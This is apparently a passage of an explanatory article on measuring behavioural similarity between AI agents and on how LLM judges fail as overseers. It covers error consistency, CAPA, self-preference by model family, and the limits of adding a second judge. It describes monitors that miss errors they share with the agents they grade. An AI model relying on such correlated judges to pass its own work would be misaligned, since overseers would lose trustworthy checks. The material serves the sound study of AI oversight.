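Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stands out for its similarity to Claude. In one task involving an exchange of items, Kimi and Claude first looked up the customer by email, which the task did not require, while GPT-5 searched by name and postcode straight away. Kimi and Claude also often opened messages with "Excellent!" or "Perfect!".

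### Does likeness show that one model learned from another?

To test the scores on a known case, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured Qwen's similarity to Claude, the teacher, and to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training. The table shows how each score changed. The last score runs from 1 to 5, and the others run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Towards the teacher | Towards the control |
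|---|---|---|
| Tool agreement | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Sequence habits | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Dependency habits | +0.27 | +0.16 |
| Action Graph Similarity | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Similarity by graph edit distance | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Response Pattern Similarity | +1.36 | +0.81 |

Action Graph Similarity rose between the student and its teacher, Claude, and fell between the student and the control model, whereas graph edit distance made the student look more like both. This is the best evidence for the new score. But about two-thirds of the rise towards Claude came from dependency habits, which also became more like the control's. Tool agreement, the component that leaves out required calls, rose by only 0.05 towards Claude.

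The experiment also had only one student, one teacher and one control. A second student trained on DeepSeek R1's runs would have been useful, because it should have moved towards R1 and away from Claude if the score works.

Yang and colleagues also report that models from the same family scored 5.9 points higher than models from different families. This figure comes from three pairs:

- Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 87.2%
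- DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3.1, at 86.7%
- DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 81.1%

Only one pair comes from different families, so we can't tell how much such pairs vary. The paper's appendix also gives scores 3 to 5 points lower for what seem to be the same pairs and tasks (82.1% for the first pair and 77.9% for the third), which makes a 5.9-point gap hard to interpret.

The evidence about Kimi is suggestive but has similar problems. When both models completed a task, Kimi's tool agreement with Claude was 0.661, compared with 0.196 between GPT-5 and Claude. Yang and colleagues describe this pattern as stable, but when both models failed, Kimi agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (0.387) than with Claude (0.355). Kimi was also 5.8 points closer to Claude than to GPT-5 overall. However, all eight models in that comparison were closer to Claude, and DeepSeek R1 had a larger gap of 7.7 points,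 so GPT-5 may be the unusual model.

The harness can affect similarity more than any of these factors. In a small test on 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues moved GPT-5 and Claude from a plain harness to OpenHands, whose instructions encourage agents to combine actions and use efficient tools. Tool agreement between the two models rose from 0.21 to 0.76.

Even a reliable similarity score would not show why two deployed models behave alike. Their developers may have bought similar training data, rewarded the same behaviour or trained on a third model's output. An accusation of copying would need other evidence, such as training records.

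### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

When one model grades another, it matters less why the two are similar. If a judge has the same gaps as the agent, it will accept the agent's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this risk by how much two models' errors overlap.

Two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1% by chance. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this 82% with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.50. This measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues correct that in a measure called CAPA, which keeps the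 formula but also uses the probability each model gives to every option:

- Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities.
- Chance agreement is a × b + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1), where a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer and n is the number of options.

With four options and averages of 0.7, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25.

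Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' answers to academic questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors were more similar to their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

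A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct, so it can overrate that model without favouring it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. They underrated more accurate models, presumably because they marked some correct answers as wrong.

Better models may not solve the problem by themselves. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study used multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier. It shows a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether making a model less similar to its judge lowers its marks.

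### Judges that prefer their own family

Some judges also seem to prefer text that resembles their own. This preference is hard to measure, since a judge may favour its own family's answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families choose between pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own answers. The judge from the Yi family gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, which is close to an even split but 7.6 points more than the 42.1% that judges from the other families gave the same answers.

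The usual way to measure a judge's bias towards its own model family is to compare its support for that family with its support for others. Awuni and colleagues found that this comparison mostly measured the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. When they instead compared different judges of the same answers, each of the four families had an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points with its own judge. Text from their own family was more predictable to judges, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Familiarity may therefore be part of the cause, though this analysis can't prove it.

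Other studies suggest that self-preference is common but not universal. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), DeepSeek V3 had almost no preference for its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges favoured their own answers, but two of the six marked down answers from other models of the same technical type. A company therefore has to test the judge it plans to use.

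None of these studies graded long runs with tool calls or tested whether a judge favours agents whose tool use resembles its own. A company therefore can't yet use Action Graph Similarity to decide which judge to avoid.

### Choosing a second judge

An obvious precaution is to add a judge from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. If two judges accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

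p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims, and their decisions on those claims have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of the false claims. Replacing the second judge with a less similar one, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. Replacing it instead with a more accurate judge, which accepts only 10% of false claims but is equally similar to the first, helps more, reducing it to 6.3%.

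Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

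Larger panels have the same problem. On one of Kohli's language tests, a majority vote of nine judges was right on 77.7% of items, while the best single judge was right on 84.2%. The average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.46, but all 15 were wrong together about as often as a correlation of 0.88 would imply.

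It makes sense to choose each judge mainly for its accuracy on human-labelled runs, and to use similarity to choose between judges of about equal accuracy. Error consistency is easy to compute from the same labels, because a judge's verdict on each run is either right or wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels. The evaluator gives both judges a claim and its opposite in separate prompts. If both judges accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. For the airline run, the two claims could be "the agent cancelled the booking that the customer asked about" and "the agent cancelled a different booking". In the experiments with models' written answers, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The check misses the shared error if both judges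 misread B-4471 as B-4417, because they will accept the first claim and reject the second.
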